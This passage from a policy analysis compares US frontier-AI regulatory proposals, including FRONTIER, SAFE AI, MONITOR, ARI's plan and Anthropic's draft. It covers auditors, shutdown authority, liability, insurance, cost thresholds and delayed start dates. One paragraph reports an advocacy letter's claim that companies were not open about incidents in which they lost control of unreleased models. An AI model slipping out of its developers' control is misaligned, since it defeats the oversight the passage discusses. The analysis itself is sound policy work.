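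The case for a single national rule is that developers shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different ones. Representative Scott Peters made this argument for the FRONTIER Act in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The argument is fairly weak now, because only three states have frontier laws and these are very similar. It will get stronger as states go further, as California would with a new bill to place third-party auditors inside AI companies. Under voluntary access, Anthropic can send its METR assessors away. The bill could fix this weakness, but only if it stops companies from choosing or dismissing their own auditors. The July FRONTIER text would have overridden the bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced on December 7 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown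 plans.

If Congress overrides state laws, federal officials need the power to update the rules that replace them. Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's institute, made this point about Anthropic's draft, which would have overridden the state laws and required a new act of Congress for any stronger standard.

### The missing layer

In the table, a dash means that the published text or descriptions mention no such provision.

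| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Liability | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets goals; private regulators set rules | Private regulators | Private regulators, under government licence | Existing law | — |
| Ball | Private bodies | Private bodies | — | Protection from claims over customers' misuse | — |
| Brundage | An expert process, public or private | Outside assessors; whistleblowers | — | — | One incentive among several |
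| ARI | Federal regulator | Government, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Officials for 72 hours, then a court | Existing law, with no protection for complying | — |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Developers, above a federal minimum | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Existing law; verifiers largely immune | — |
| MONITOR | Federal regulator | Independent verifiers | Federal regulator, by refusing approval | — | — |
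| SAFE AI (draft) | Government | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Developers liable for unintended actions | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court | — | — |
| California auditor bill | — | Auditors inside companies | — | — | — |

Only Brundage's list includes insurance, and just as one way to reward safer companies. Leaving out insurance matters most in the SAFE AI draft, which would increase developers' liability without ensuring that they could pay.

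The omission is understandable because nobody sells enough cover for a catastrophe, so Congress would have to settle for a modest mandate or push developers into a mutual insurer, as Trout suggests. The extended version of Shavell's example also supports making it easier for victims to sue before requiring insurance.

But the bills would also produce much of the information an insurer needs. Under the July FRONTIER text, a verifier would have to assess each very large developer at least every six months and report promptly if an earlier finding stopped being valid. The developer could pass those reports to an underwriter. Congress could start by requiring every registered developer to disclose how much insurance it has and which AI losses its policies exclude. Disclosure would cost almost nothing and would show how much of a large claim the developer's insurance could pay.

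### Cost and concentration

Every outside assessment is a fixed cost, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Suppose continuous assessment costs $20 million a year. A developer at the July FRONTIER bill's threshold for "very large" companies would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the assessment would add 0.6% to its spending. For a developer at ARI's threshold of $100 million a year, it would add 20%. Requiring a licence for every release could also protect established companies from new competitors, since a licensing delay hurts a company more if it has only one product.

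The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that they have tied the heaviest duties to spending so that smaller companies can focus on building new products. This spares those companies the cost of the heaviest duties but leaves a gap if one of them builds something dangerous. The July text makes the gap hard to close, because it lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. ARI wants the regulator to review its computing threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. A better way to limit costs would be to require inexpensive measures, such as incident reports, from every developer whose models pass a test of dangerous capability, and reserve continuous assessment for the largest developers.

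### Slow start dates

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The July FRONTIER bill would be hardly faster. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one. Even if the department licensed a verifier on the day it finished the rules, the first assessment might not begin for 18 months, and the first report could come six months after that. Developers often replace their models within a year, so the models that prompted the law might never be assessed.

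Part of the delay is unavoidable because the government needs to hire people who can test these systems, and a rushed licensing process would approve bad verifiers. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model would begin almost at once, which covers the most urgent dangers if somebody notices them. Whoever notices is likely to be a company employee or an assessor such as METR, so Congress should at least start whistleblower protection and incident reporting immediately, since neither requires new testing staff. Keeping the state laws in force during the wait would also help.

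### Rules written by the companies

In September 2026 twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards. The letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for compulsory independent evaluation and for states to keep the right to go beyond federal standards. The groups argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

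The usual reply is that companies understand their systems much better than officials do, so standards written without them would soon be out of date or wrong. This is a good reason to consult companies, but a weaker one for letting them write the standard they will be judged by, since their lawyers will favour promises that are hard to break. ARI's plan counters this tendency by letting the regulator require a stronger precaution of every developer in the next round once one developer has shown that it is feasible. One drawback is that a developer might hide a promising precaution to avoid having to adopt it permanently.

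Government standards have a weakness in Case C, because a regulator that writes the rules may become reluctant to revise its list of dangers. Ball's plan offers some protection against this by using several private bodies with different methods. ARI's proposal offers part of the same protection by having two examiners check each developer, though both would work to the same federal standard.

### Is existing law enough?

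The Trump administration's preference for existing liability law over new rules has advantages. Existing law needs no new agency and applies to companies of every size. The largest developers can't capture it the way they can capture a licensing office, and an official can't use it to punish a company for political reasons.

Rules and liability can operate together, so none of the three federal bills is a reason to give up those advantages. But existing law alone would do little for most victims in Cases A and C. If the administration wants to rely on courts, the liability clause in the SAFE AI draft is closer to what it needs than the existing law it is defending.
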